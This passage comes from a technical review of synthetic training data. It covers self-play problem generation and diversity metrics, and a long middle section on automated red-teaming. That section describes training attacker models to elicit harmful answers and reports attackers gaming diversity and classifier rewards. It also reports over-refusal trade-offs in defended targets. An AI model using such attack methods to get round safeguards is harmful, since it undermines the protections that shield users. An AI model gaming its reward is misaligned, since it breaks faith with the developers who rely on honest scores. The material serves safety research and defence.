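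R-Zero's challenger can earn the full reward of 0.5 for a flawed problem, such as a question with two possible readings where the solver's answers split evenly between them.

Some generated problems have no answer. Li and colleagues print a series of the challenger's number theory problems to show how they become more sophisticated. The first-round problem is to find the smallest n for which n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such n exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even. The fifth-round problem looks much more advanced, but it is impossible too. It requires, among other things, that a certain quantity leave a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n. Every n has 1 as a divisor, and dividing by 1 always leaves 0, which isn't prime.

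Kwan and colleagues measured the trade-off between difficulty and correctness. OpenSIR only rewards the difficulty of a problem if the share of answers that agree lies within set limits. They lowered the minimum share and had GPT-5 solve 300 problems from each version:

| Minimum agreement | Labels that matched GPT-5's answer | GPT-5's success rate | Small model's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
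| 0.5 | 71% | 90% | 29.57 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 81% | 27.81 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 78% | 25.97 |

The lower limits made the problems somewhat harder but the labels much worse, and the last version gained almost nothing from training. (Simula had a similar result with law questions, where a weak teacher made the harder examples less useful.) For this reason, OpenSIR aims for about 70% agreement, well above the other systems' targets. The best target therefore depends on how the pipeline checks answers, because a 25% success rate on an executable test indicates a hard problem, while 25% agreement in a majority vote may just indicate a bad one.

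Even in OpenSIR's best version, about 29% of the labels disagreed with GPT-5. The model still outscored versions trained on more than 7,000 human-written examples, so some label noise is tolerable.

Bad labels may also explain part of R-Zero's decline, which Li and colleagues attribute to repetition. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept R-Zero's penalty for similar wording within a batch and didn't use a memory or compare solutions. They replaced the majority vote with a judge model that trains alongside the challenger and solver. Their system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with declined after two. They credit the judge's training for the sustained improvement. J-Zero differs from R-Zero in other ways, including a judge that was already a capable reward model at the start, but its results suggest that repetition isn't the only cause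 of the decline.

### Documents and real problems as anchors

A challenger that starts with no data can only draw on what the model already knows. Chae and colleagues found signs that this limits what the solver can learn. Models trained with Absolute Zero beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

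In SPICE, each problem starts from one of 20,000 documents. The challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the text, and the solver must answer without the passage. Given a passage about the solar system, the challenger first wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon. Later in training, it used the same passage to write a question about the distance to a star that an alien moon exactly covers during an eclipse. The moon is 3,475 km across and 374,000 km away, and the star is 1,391,000 km across. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km.

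With documents, the four-billion-parameter model reached an average of 43.9, compared with 40.7 without them. The experiment can't show how much of this comes from variety, because the documents also provide more reliable answers. The choice of documents clearly affects what the solver learns, though:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
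| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

D2Evo instead starts from human-written problems. In each round, it tests the solver on about 7,000 of them and selects those of medium difficulty as anchors. The challenger receives an anchor with its solution and subject, and writes a new problem of similar difficulty. The solver then trains on the anchors and the new problems together. As the solver improves, harder anchors replace the ones that have become easy.

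After three rounds, the smaller Qwen model averaged 51.35 on mathematics, having used about 1,400 real problems. Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version of D2Evo | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.35 | 55.32 |
| Separate models for challenger and solver | 49.99 | 53.14 |
| Random anchors of any difficulty | 49.22 | 53.11 |
| Solver trained on anchors only | 48.71 | 53.55 |
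| No challenger at all | 47.94 | 51.40 |

The new problems therefore added something the real ones lacked, and anchors of suitable difficulty worked better than random ones. The labels also improved as the problems became harder. For the smaller model, the share of labels matching GPT-5.2's answers rose from 65% after the first round to 76% after the third. But D2Evo also uses GPT-5.2 to check labels before training, so some of its advantage over R-Zero may come from having a much stronger critic.

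Problems built from real material can still lack variety. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the challenger to put bugs into real software, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The solver learned more when the challenger had to remove whole sections of code, and most when the challenger could also undo changes from the project's history. Wei and colleagues also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make while working on something else.

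A challenger may also drift towards generic tasks that have nothing to do with the document it receives, as happened in *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) when tasks weren't checked. In *SCOPE*, the challenger generates open-ended tasks, such as summaries and plans, from Wikipedia articles, and a fixed judge model writes a marking scheme from the article. To prevent this drift, the judge also rejects tasks that aren't based on the article or don't clearly identify what they are about.

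The solver's failures can also be used to choose which properties of the data to vary. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) generates customer service tasks from a list of properties, such as the customer's request and the company's rules. If the solver keeps failing at refunds, the cause could be the arithmetic or the order of the steps, so more refund tasks may not help. After each round, the system looks for such causes and adds them to the list as new properties to vary. On two tests of agents that use software tools, the resulting models succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than those trained with the best competing method.

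## Training models to write varied adversarial prompts

Safety researchers use a pair of models much like the challenger and solver, but with a simpler reward. An attacker writes prompts, and it earns more the more often they lead another model, the target, to give a harmful answer. Researchers call this search for failures red-teaming. It produces training data in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt.
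2. The target answers it.
3. A judge, usually a safety classifier or a prompted language model, scores how harmful the answer is.
4. The developer pairs each successful prompt with a refusal and trains the target on the pairs.

Some developers also add harmless requests with helpful answers, since a target that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

An attacker facing a fixed target can earn the full reward indefinitely by repeating a single prompt, whereas a challenger has to keep changing its problems as the solver improves. Repeated prompts make poor training data, because a target trained on one prompt a thousand times may still give a harmful answer to a different one.

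### Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

Attackers usually train on the KL-regularised objective from the third section, with the judge's score as the reward, so ideal training scales each prompt's probability in proportion to exp(reward/β). Suppose an attacker starts with ten equally likely kinds of prompt, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine 80%.

| β | Share of the best kind after training |
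|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

With the smallest β, the attacker's success rate rises from 81% to 90%, but it loses nine useful kinds of prompt. A larger β would preserve them but also keep the attacker close to the original model. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes attacks less effective if the original model was bad at attacking.

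In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used plain reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a small Gemma model. The attacker succeeded 98% of the time, but its prompts were nearly identical. When the researchers tried those prompts on ten other models, the success rate was 91% on one and zero on the other nine.

The obvious repair is to pay the attacker for novelty as well. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* adds two kinds of term to the objective:

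R(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + Σ λᵢ Bᵢ(x)

Here x is the attacker's prompt and y is the target's answer. The entropy bonus, −log π(x), is large for prompts to which the attacker assigned low probability. Each Bᵢ measures how little the prompt resembles earlier ones, in wording or in embedding. Each time the attacker repeats a prompt, its novelty falls, and so does the reward for repeating it.

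Other researchers have had mixed results with this reward. In the experiment with the Gemma target, none of the prompts from an attacker trained this way succeeded. Lee and colleagues found that, on older targets with little safety training, it produced successful prompts but not very diverse ones. These tests come from people proposing rival methods, who may have spent less effort tuning the older one. Still, a weakness in the formula would explain both outcomes. Because the formula adds its terms together, an attacker can get a high total from novelty even if every attack fails, or from successful attacks that hardly vary.

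### A grid with one prompt in each cell

Rainbow Teaming avoids this trade-off by making attacks compete only with others of the same kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted it from quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories. Their grid had ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, so it had 100 cells with room for one prompt in each. None of the models involved needed training during the search. Each iteration went as follows:

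1. The program picked a prompt from the grid, and a different cell for the new prompt. It favoured cells whose current prompts were weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrote the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's category of harm and once to fit its style.
3. The program discarded the rewrite if its wording overlapped too much with the original.
4. The target answered the new prompt. A judge model compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that led to the more harmful answer kept the place.

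The judge compared answers instead of scoring them because, with scores, no later prompt could replace one that already had the maximum. It made each comparison several times, with the answers in both orders, and the majority verdict decided the result.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama models with safety training, according to GPT-4. The search did worse when the mutator wrote every prompt from scratch or only rewrote prompts within their own cell.

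The overlap check in step 3 discarded about 24% of the rewrites, and it shows why a full grid is weak evidence of diversity:

| | Success rate | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the overlap check | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without it | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

Without the check, the search copied its most effective prompts, with small changes, into many cells. A count of filled cells would not have revealed this, because one prompt can plausibly fit several categories.

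The same search can find ordinary mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to collect trivia questions that a small Llama model answered wrongly, judged against a larger one's answers. The grid's dimensions were topic, question word and length. Building on earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for writing each question from scratch, and made the wording less repetitive.

The grid is written in advance, so it can have gaps, and the search also depends on how well the mutator can attack without training. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by training several specialised attackers, with a reward for staying within an assigned cell. The paper reports 27.63% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods. Part of that gain is expected because the earlier methods had no reward for covering this particular grid.

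### Separating varied goals from effective prompts

A language model can easily list hundreds of things an attacker might want, but it is bad at writing prompts that achieve them. Reinforcement learning is good at producing effective prompts but bad at producing varied ones. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore split the work into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. First, a language model wrote a large set of goals, each with a question to check whether an attack had achieved it. One harmless goal was to make the target urge daily exercise in an answer about something else, and the question was whether the text urged daily exercise. They then trained an attacker to write effective prompts for these goals.

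The attacker made several attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. Its reward was a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success is the judge's score. R_example applies only to the first attempt and rewards similarity to a simple example written for that goal, which ties the attacker to a varied set of starting points. R_diversity applies to all later attempts and rewards difference from the attacker's earlier attempts. A term that doesn't apply is a constant.

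Multiplying the scores for success and diversity prevents the attacker from neglecting one for the other. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 1, and one prompt scores 1 for success and 0 for diversity, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.6 on both. Their sums are similar, at 1, 1 and 1.2, but their products are 0, 0 and 0.36, so only the third prompt gets any reward.

Measuring diversity by ordinary embedding similarity would cause a problem here. All attempts at a goal share its subject, so they look alike even when the approach changes. Beutel and colleagues remove the subject before comparing. They take the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch, find the directions these span, and subtract from each prompt's embedding φ the part that lies in those directions:

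φ_style = φ − φP

R_diversity = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between the φ_style of this attempt and of any earlier one)

P is the matrix that projects an embedding onto the goal directions. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the first represents the goal. Two attempts at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.64, so their ordinary diversity score is 0.36. Removing the goal coordinate leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which have a similarity of 0 and a diversity score of 1. An exact copy of an attempt scores 0 with or without the goal coordinate.

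The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with higher numbers meaning more diversity:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
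| Goals and examples, single attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, ordinary similarity | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style-only similarity (full method) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method scores 17 points lower on success than plain reinforcement learning but seven times as high on diversity. The differences between the last three rows are less certain because results varied a good deal among the three runs of each method.

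The success rates come from a general safety classifier, which doesn't check whether the target did what the goal specified. Judged by each goal's own question, the single-attempt version succeeded only 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts only 3%. The reward averaged the two judgements, and the attackers mostly learned to pass the classifier without meeting the goal, so the varied goals added less variety than intended. In a second task, where the goal's question was the only test of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and was almost as diverse (0.20 against 0.23).

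### Diversity that readers could not see

Once diversity is part of the reward, an attacker can learn to raise the score without varying its attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to a prompt was an easy way to do this, because the extra words changed the embedding but not the attack. They therefore introduced R_length, which does not affect the reward for short prompts but reduces it for long ones by at most half.

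The curiosity attacker scored four times as high on diversity as plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts still looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the training method instead of adding a diversity term. They used a GFlowNet, the kind of model that planned tutoring conversations in an earlier section. Each token of the prompt is one move, and the reward is:

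R(x) = exp(average of log p_harm / β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here p_harm is the judge's probability that the target's answer is harmful, with its logarithm averaged over several answers. The second factor favours natural text, because p_ref(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original model.

Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward does not guarantee variety, because a small β makes the reward peak more sharply. If two equally natural prompts have p_harm of 0.8 and 0.4, the attacker should write them in a ratio of 2 to 1 when β is 1, but 1,024 to 1 when β is 0.1. With γ = 1, the target distribution is the same as the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with log p_harm as the reward. In practice, GFlowNet training differs in how the attacker explores. It can learn from prompts that the attacker's current version did not write, so Lee and colleagues drew about half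 of the training prompts from a store of earlier ones and generated many of the rest at varied temperatures.

This attacker succeeded only 12% of the time against the Gemma target, which has safety training. Lee and colleagues suspect that successful prompts were too rare to guide its training. They also found β hard to set, since most values reduced either success or diversity. They therefore added a short second stage, in which they collected every prompt from the first stage that was harmful and natural enough, went back to the original model, and fine-tuned it on those prompts. Each prompt counts equally, so the highest-scoring ones don't dominate the training. The success rate rose to 85% against Gemma and was between 23% and 77% against the ten other models. The second stage took two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

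Even GFlowNets can collapse, though. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, had several attackers write 1,024 prompts each against a small Qwen model, grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, and counted the groups:

| Attacker | Success rate | Groups of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity reward | 37% | 4 |
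| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Reinforcement learning produced about 940 successful prompts, and they fell into three groups.

Kwon and colleagues blame two features of the standard method. One is that the model has to estimate Z, the sum of all rewards, and a bad estimate makes training unstable. They avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs:

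loss = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If one prompt has three times the reward of another, the loss is zero when the attacker is three times as likely to write the first prompt as the second, whatever Z is. They also skip pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because small differences are mostly noise.

The other feature is the reward for naturalness. Without it, attackers start to produce gibberish, which safety classifiers often give a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3. But rewarding overall probability under the original model also penalises any unusual prompt. Kwon and colleagues instead look only at the few least likely tokens in a prompt, and set the reward to zero if these are too improbable.

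This last change contributed the most to the improvement, raising the number of groups from 14 to 67 with the standard loss. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised the number to 108, and skipping noisy pairs raised it to 121. So a poorly designed naturalness reward had been suppressing much of the variety the GFlowNet was meant to produce.

### How much diversity an attacker keeps

Training the target as well as the attacker doesn't seem to be enough to make the attacker vary its prompts, even though a repeated attack should eventually stop working. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained both models in alternation with group relative policy optimisation, and the attacker's prompts still settled into a narrow set of approaches.

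Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce and measure this loss. In each round, an attacker with 14 billion parameters had two training updates and a smaller target had one. The attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. After every update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 held-out harmful requests. Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, compares how far apart these prompts are with how far apart they were before training:

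retention after update u = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

For each request b, d_b is the mean cosine distance between all pairs of valid prompts. Comparing prompts for the same request keeps differences in subject out of the score. The results for three runs were:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
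| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success at first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success at first attempt, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Tava measured success against the original target, so the last two rows show the attacker improving, whatever the trained target had learned. In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. A developer who stopped measuring those runs after a few updates would have concluded that training increased variety.

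Some of the decline comes from prompt length. Prompts grew longer in all three runs, and longer prompts tended to have embeddings that were closer together even before training. Comparing prompts of similar length reduces the estimated decline from 37–39% to 28–32%.

Runs that retain similar amounts of diversity can also differ in their mix of strategies. Tava sorted the successful prompts into seven families of strategy by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. After 24 updates, the first and third runs had both kept about 63% of their diversity. But one family made up 79% of successes in the first run and only 32% in the third, where three other families each made up 17% to 30%. The family labels rely on the same embedding model as the retention score, and nobody checked them by hand.

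The study is careful but covers a small case. Tava ended training after seeing that diversity had fallen below a threshold in all three runs, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The study also had no comparison run with a fixed target or a different reward, so it can't show what caused the loss of diversity.

Attempts to keep the attacker's prompts varied have had limited success. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of each token more random. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept token choices varied, but the attacker's main strategy stayed the same, since a model can express one strategy in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead, but they didn't test this.

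A diversity reward can also make training fail. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, gave an attacker model tens of thousands of different instructions, combining goals with suggested approaches. Reinforcement learning made it much more successful, but its successful prompts became slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. They then added a reward for prompts that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacker's prompts became more diverse than the untrained model's, and it did better on goals it had not trained on, with only a small loss on familiar ones. But adding the reward to the configuration that had worked best without it made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded.

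Padmakumar and colleagues ran each configuration once and gave both rewards equal weight, so better settings might prevent the collapse. Their design also compares new prompts only with a fixed set, so an attacker could earn the full diversity reward by repeating a single prompt unlike any in that set. Beutel and colleagues' reward doesn't allow this within a series of attempts, because it compares each attempt with the earlier ones.

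### Effects on the targets

Training on adversarial prompts reliably protects a target against more prompts from the same source. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with prompts that worked against a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and tested it on the other three:

| Test | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
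|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three held-out grids | 92% | 0.3% |
| An unrelated attack method, PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the trained model | 92% | 39% |

The last row is the most realistic, because real attackers also adapt. The near-zero result on held-out prompts shows that the model had learned to refuse prompts like those from the first search, but a second search still found new weaknesses. Training lowered the model's helpfulness rating and its scores on GSM8K and a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point each.

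To compare sources of data, Lee and colleagues trained copies of the Gemma model on 1,024 prompts from each attacker. The copy trained on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet's attacks. Kwon and colleagues ran a similar tournament. Each column of this table is a target trained on one attacker's prompts, and each row gives the success rate of an attacker against it:

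| Attacker | Untrained target | Trained on GFlowNet prompts | Trained on Rainbow Teaming prompts | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 5% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 23% | 83% | 0.8% |

The most varied prompts gave the best protection, but among the other methods, more groups didn't reliably mean better protection. Rainbow Teaming's successful prompts fell into 33 groups and the GFlowNet's into only 18, yet the GFlowNet's prompts protected the target much better. Rainbow Teaming's prompts stay within a fixed grid, which may leave out attacks that a trained attacker finds. They also succeeded less often, so some of the training examples may not have matched any real weakness.

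A model can easily achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, so that rate means little without a test on harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report both. During training, they rewarded the target for answering harmless requests usefully as well as for resisting attacks. The next table compares it with targets trained by Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, two earlier methods that also train attacker and target together. All the targets started from the same Qwen model. WildJailbreak and the in-the-wild prompts are outside collections of attacks, and XSTest consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

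| Target | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, in-the-wild prompts | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 39% | 96% | 99% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41% | 37% | 83% | 98% |
| AdvGame | 9% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 32% | 26% | 96% | 96% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 21% | 24% | 94% | 89% |

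AdvGame resisted unfamiliar attacks best but refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. The target trained against the smaller attacker refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but remained fairly easy to attack. Training against a larger attacker improved its resistance but also increased refusals, mostly of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Tava's targets refused at most two more of 56 harmless requests than before.

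Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the target remained weak against the in-the-wild prompts because their attacker's range was narrow. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a target against a more varied attacker. The larger attacker's stronger results show that attack quality also matters, and none of these experiments varied diversity while holding quality constant.

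## Whether more diverse data trains better models

The methods in the previous sections rest on the assumption that more varied data trains a better student model. Many of the experiments support this assumption, but few test it directly, because the more varied datasets usually differ in other ways too.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If a student trained on a varied dataset beats one trained on a repetitive dataset, variety is a convincing explanation only if the two datasets are otherwise alike:

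| What should be equal | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | A larger set usually has more kinds of example, but it also gives the student more practice |
| Correctness | A pipeline may correct answers and widen the topics at the same time, as *BARE* does |
| Difficulty | Unusual problems are often harder, and harder problems may teach more |
| Length | Longer solutions give the student more text to learn from, and they lower many diversity scores |
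| Closeness to the test | One set may just have more problems like those in the test |

Simula's student-model results don't separate the effect of diversity from that of difficulty. OpenSIR's ablation comes closer to separating them, but removing the diversity reward may also have changed how hard the problems were.

A developer who doesn't know what tasks the student model will face wants varied data because it is more likely to include something close to those tasks. Results on tests that resemble the seed data therefore need to be considered separately from results on tests that don't.

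### Diversity in what examples teach

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, measure diversity by what a model would learn from each example, not by the text itself. The gradient of an example's loss shows how the model's parameters would have to change to predict that example better. After one small training step on example z, the loss on another example z′ falls roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients:

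(loss on z′ before) − (loss on z′ after) ∝ ∇l(z) · ∇l(z′)

Training on z helps with z′ if their gradients point the same way, but not if they are at right angles. When z′ isn't known in advance, training examples whose gradients point in many directions are the safer choice.

Their score, G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. A small proxy model with half a billion parameters computes the gradient for each example's answer, given its question. The program scales every gradient to length 1.
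2. A random projection shrinks each gradient from about half a billion numbers to 1,024. This nearly preserves the dot products.
3. The program computes the Vendi score, with the dot products as similarities.

With 1,024 coordinates, the score can't exceed 1,024, however large the dataset is. In practice it is much lower, about 50 to 60 for some sets of 10,000 mathematics problems.

Gradients group problems differently from embeddings. In one problem, Jenny has 6 Pokémon cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, and Richard has three times as many as Orlando. The question is how many they have in all. The nearest problem by embedding is also about collecting Pokémon cards. The nearest by gradient is about lemons but has the same structure, a chain of comparisons followed by a sum.

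### 300 datasets from the same pool

To test the score, Jung and colleagues had a large Qwen model write 1.5 million mathematics problems and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They drew 300 subsets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples each. Random subsets would all have been about equally diverse, so they balanced some across clusters of similar examples and built others by repeatedly adding near neighbours. They trained a small model on each subset.

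The table gives the rank correlation between each diversity score and the students' results. The familiar tests are GSM8K and MATH, which also supplied the seeds.

| Diversity score | Unfamiliar mathematics tests | Unfamiliar inference tests | Familiar mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of labelled skills | 0.81 | – | 0.70 |
| Vendi score with text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
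| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

G-Vendi was the best predictor throughout, but the ordinary embedding scores also predicted fairly well here. On unfamiliar tests, a diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000 from the same pool. On familiar tests, size mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt the student models, but above a certain level, more diversity didn't reliably help.

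This is the strongest evidence in favour of diversity, because the subsets compared are the same size and come from the same pipeline. They may still differ in difficulty, since a subset with more kinds of problem may also have more hard ones. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi can't rank datasets from different pipelines. Wrong solutions may also have unusual gradients, so a set full of errors could get a high G-Vendi score.

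They also compared two ways of being diverse. For one dataset, the generator received 10,000 different seed problems but only 100 personas. For the other, it received 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. These are the results for samples of 10,000 examples:

| | Many seed problems | Many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score with text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Student's relative score on unfamiliar tests | 54.8 | 38.2 |

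The embedding score favoured the worse dataset, probably because the personas varied the settings more than the calculations.

### Generating towards rare gradients

Prismatic Synthesis, the generation method that Jung and colleagues built on these gradients, repeats three steps:

1. Sort the existing examples into clusters by gradient, with about one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show the generator a few examples from the pool and have it write new ones.
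3. Keep a new example only if it falls into one of the smaller half of the clusters.

The generator gets no description of what is rare, so the loop depends on rejecting common examples. But accepted examples join the pool and appear in later prompts, which should gradually make the generator's output more unusual.

The loop produced a million problems from an initial 94,000. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters attempted each problem three times, and the pipeline kept the problem if at least two of the answers agreed. A student model with seven billion parameters, trained on the resulting data, averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on solutions from a model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 72.8%.

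That comparison changes the problems, the teacher and the filtering all at once, so it can't show how much the gradients helped. Comparing Prismatic Synthesis with simpler ways of generating problems is more useful. Plain prompting and persona prompting both stopped improving the student between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. Persona prompting worked better below 5,000 examples but ended up level with plain prompting. Data from Prismatic Synthesis was still improving the student beyond 100,000 examples.

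### Filling in missing features

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, found one feature that was active on questions about whom to rob and another that was active on requests for help cheating on tests.

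They define a dataset's feature coverage as:

coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a large reference collection

A language model labels which features are relevant to the task. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 0.75 and 50 features are missing.

For each missing feature, a generator writes several candidate examples from a description of the feature. The program picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and shows both to the generator as a contrast. The generator then writes new examples, and the program keeps only those that activate the feature above a threshold.

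In toxicity detection, coverage correlated at about 0.93 with the student's performance. The performance measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks toxic requests above harmless ones. Other diversity scores did much worse:

- The share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58, and the share of distinct word pairs −0.33.
- The variety of part-of-speech pairs had a correlation of −0.66.
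- Measures of how widely the embeddings spread had weak and inconsistent correlations.

The entropy of word pairs had a correlation of +0.57, so not every wording score failed. But more unusual words don't help a detector much if they have nothing to do with toxicity.

A test with a fixed number of examples gives better evidence than these correlations. Li and colleagues generated 200 examples each time, but spread them over 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Performance rose at each step. They also varied how they chose what to generate:

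| What guided the new examples | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 39.0 |
| Sparse clusters of ordinary activations | 45.6 |
| Random features | 50.6 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.6 |

About half of the gain came from using features at all, and the other half from choosing relevant ones that were missing. Coverage therefore combines variety with relevance to the task, so its high correlation doesn't show that variety alone is enough. The method also did little for reasoning, raising GSM8K accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.5 points in three models. This may be because multi-step reasoning depends on several layers of the model, while the autoencoder uses only one.

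### One setting behind seven points

The researchers behind *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* tried to separate closeness from variety by scoring each one against a reference dataset:

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)
diversity = exp(−(M − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text. M is the average distance from a generated text to the reference text it is matched with, when the matching has to use all the reference texts equally. κ is the average distance between two random reference texts.

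Suppose four reference problems lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and all four generated problems lie at 0. Each generated problem coincides with a reference problem, so N is 0 and fidelity is 1. Matching each generated problem to a different reference problem gives distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so M is 1.5. With κ = 1.25, diversity is exp(−1.2), or 0.30.

The researchers applied both scores to the seven synthetic versions of GSM8K from the first section, which differ in their number of seeds. The reference was a separate set with one rewrite of every training problem, which kept differences between human and model style from affecting the scores. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each version. The models' accuracy on the GSM8K test had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and −0.67 with fidelity.

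The sets are similar in size, and one strong model wrote the solutions for all of them. But the researchers changed only the number of seeds, and both diversity and accuracy rose with it, so the seven points are not independent tests of the diversity score. The number of seeds would probably correlate strongly with accuracy too, as would anything else that rises steadily with it.

Even if the seven points were independent, the correlation estimates would be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.82 to almost 1 for diversity and from −0.95 to +0.17 for fidelity. The lack of a significant result for fidelity therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant, especially since fidelity hardly varied among these sets.

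More seeds also brought the data closer to the test, because the seeds and the test problems both come from GSM8K. But the reference set contained only rewrites and still trained a better student than the original training set did, so the benefit doesn't depend on including the original problems. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand variations on seven problems make poor training data, but much weaker evidence about whether the diversity score would pick the better of two datasets from different generators.

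### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

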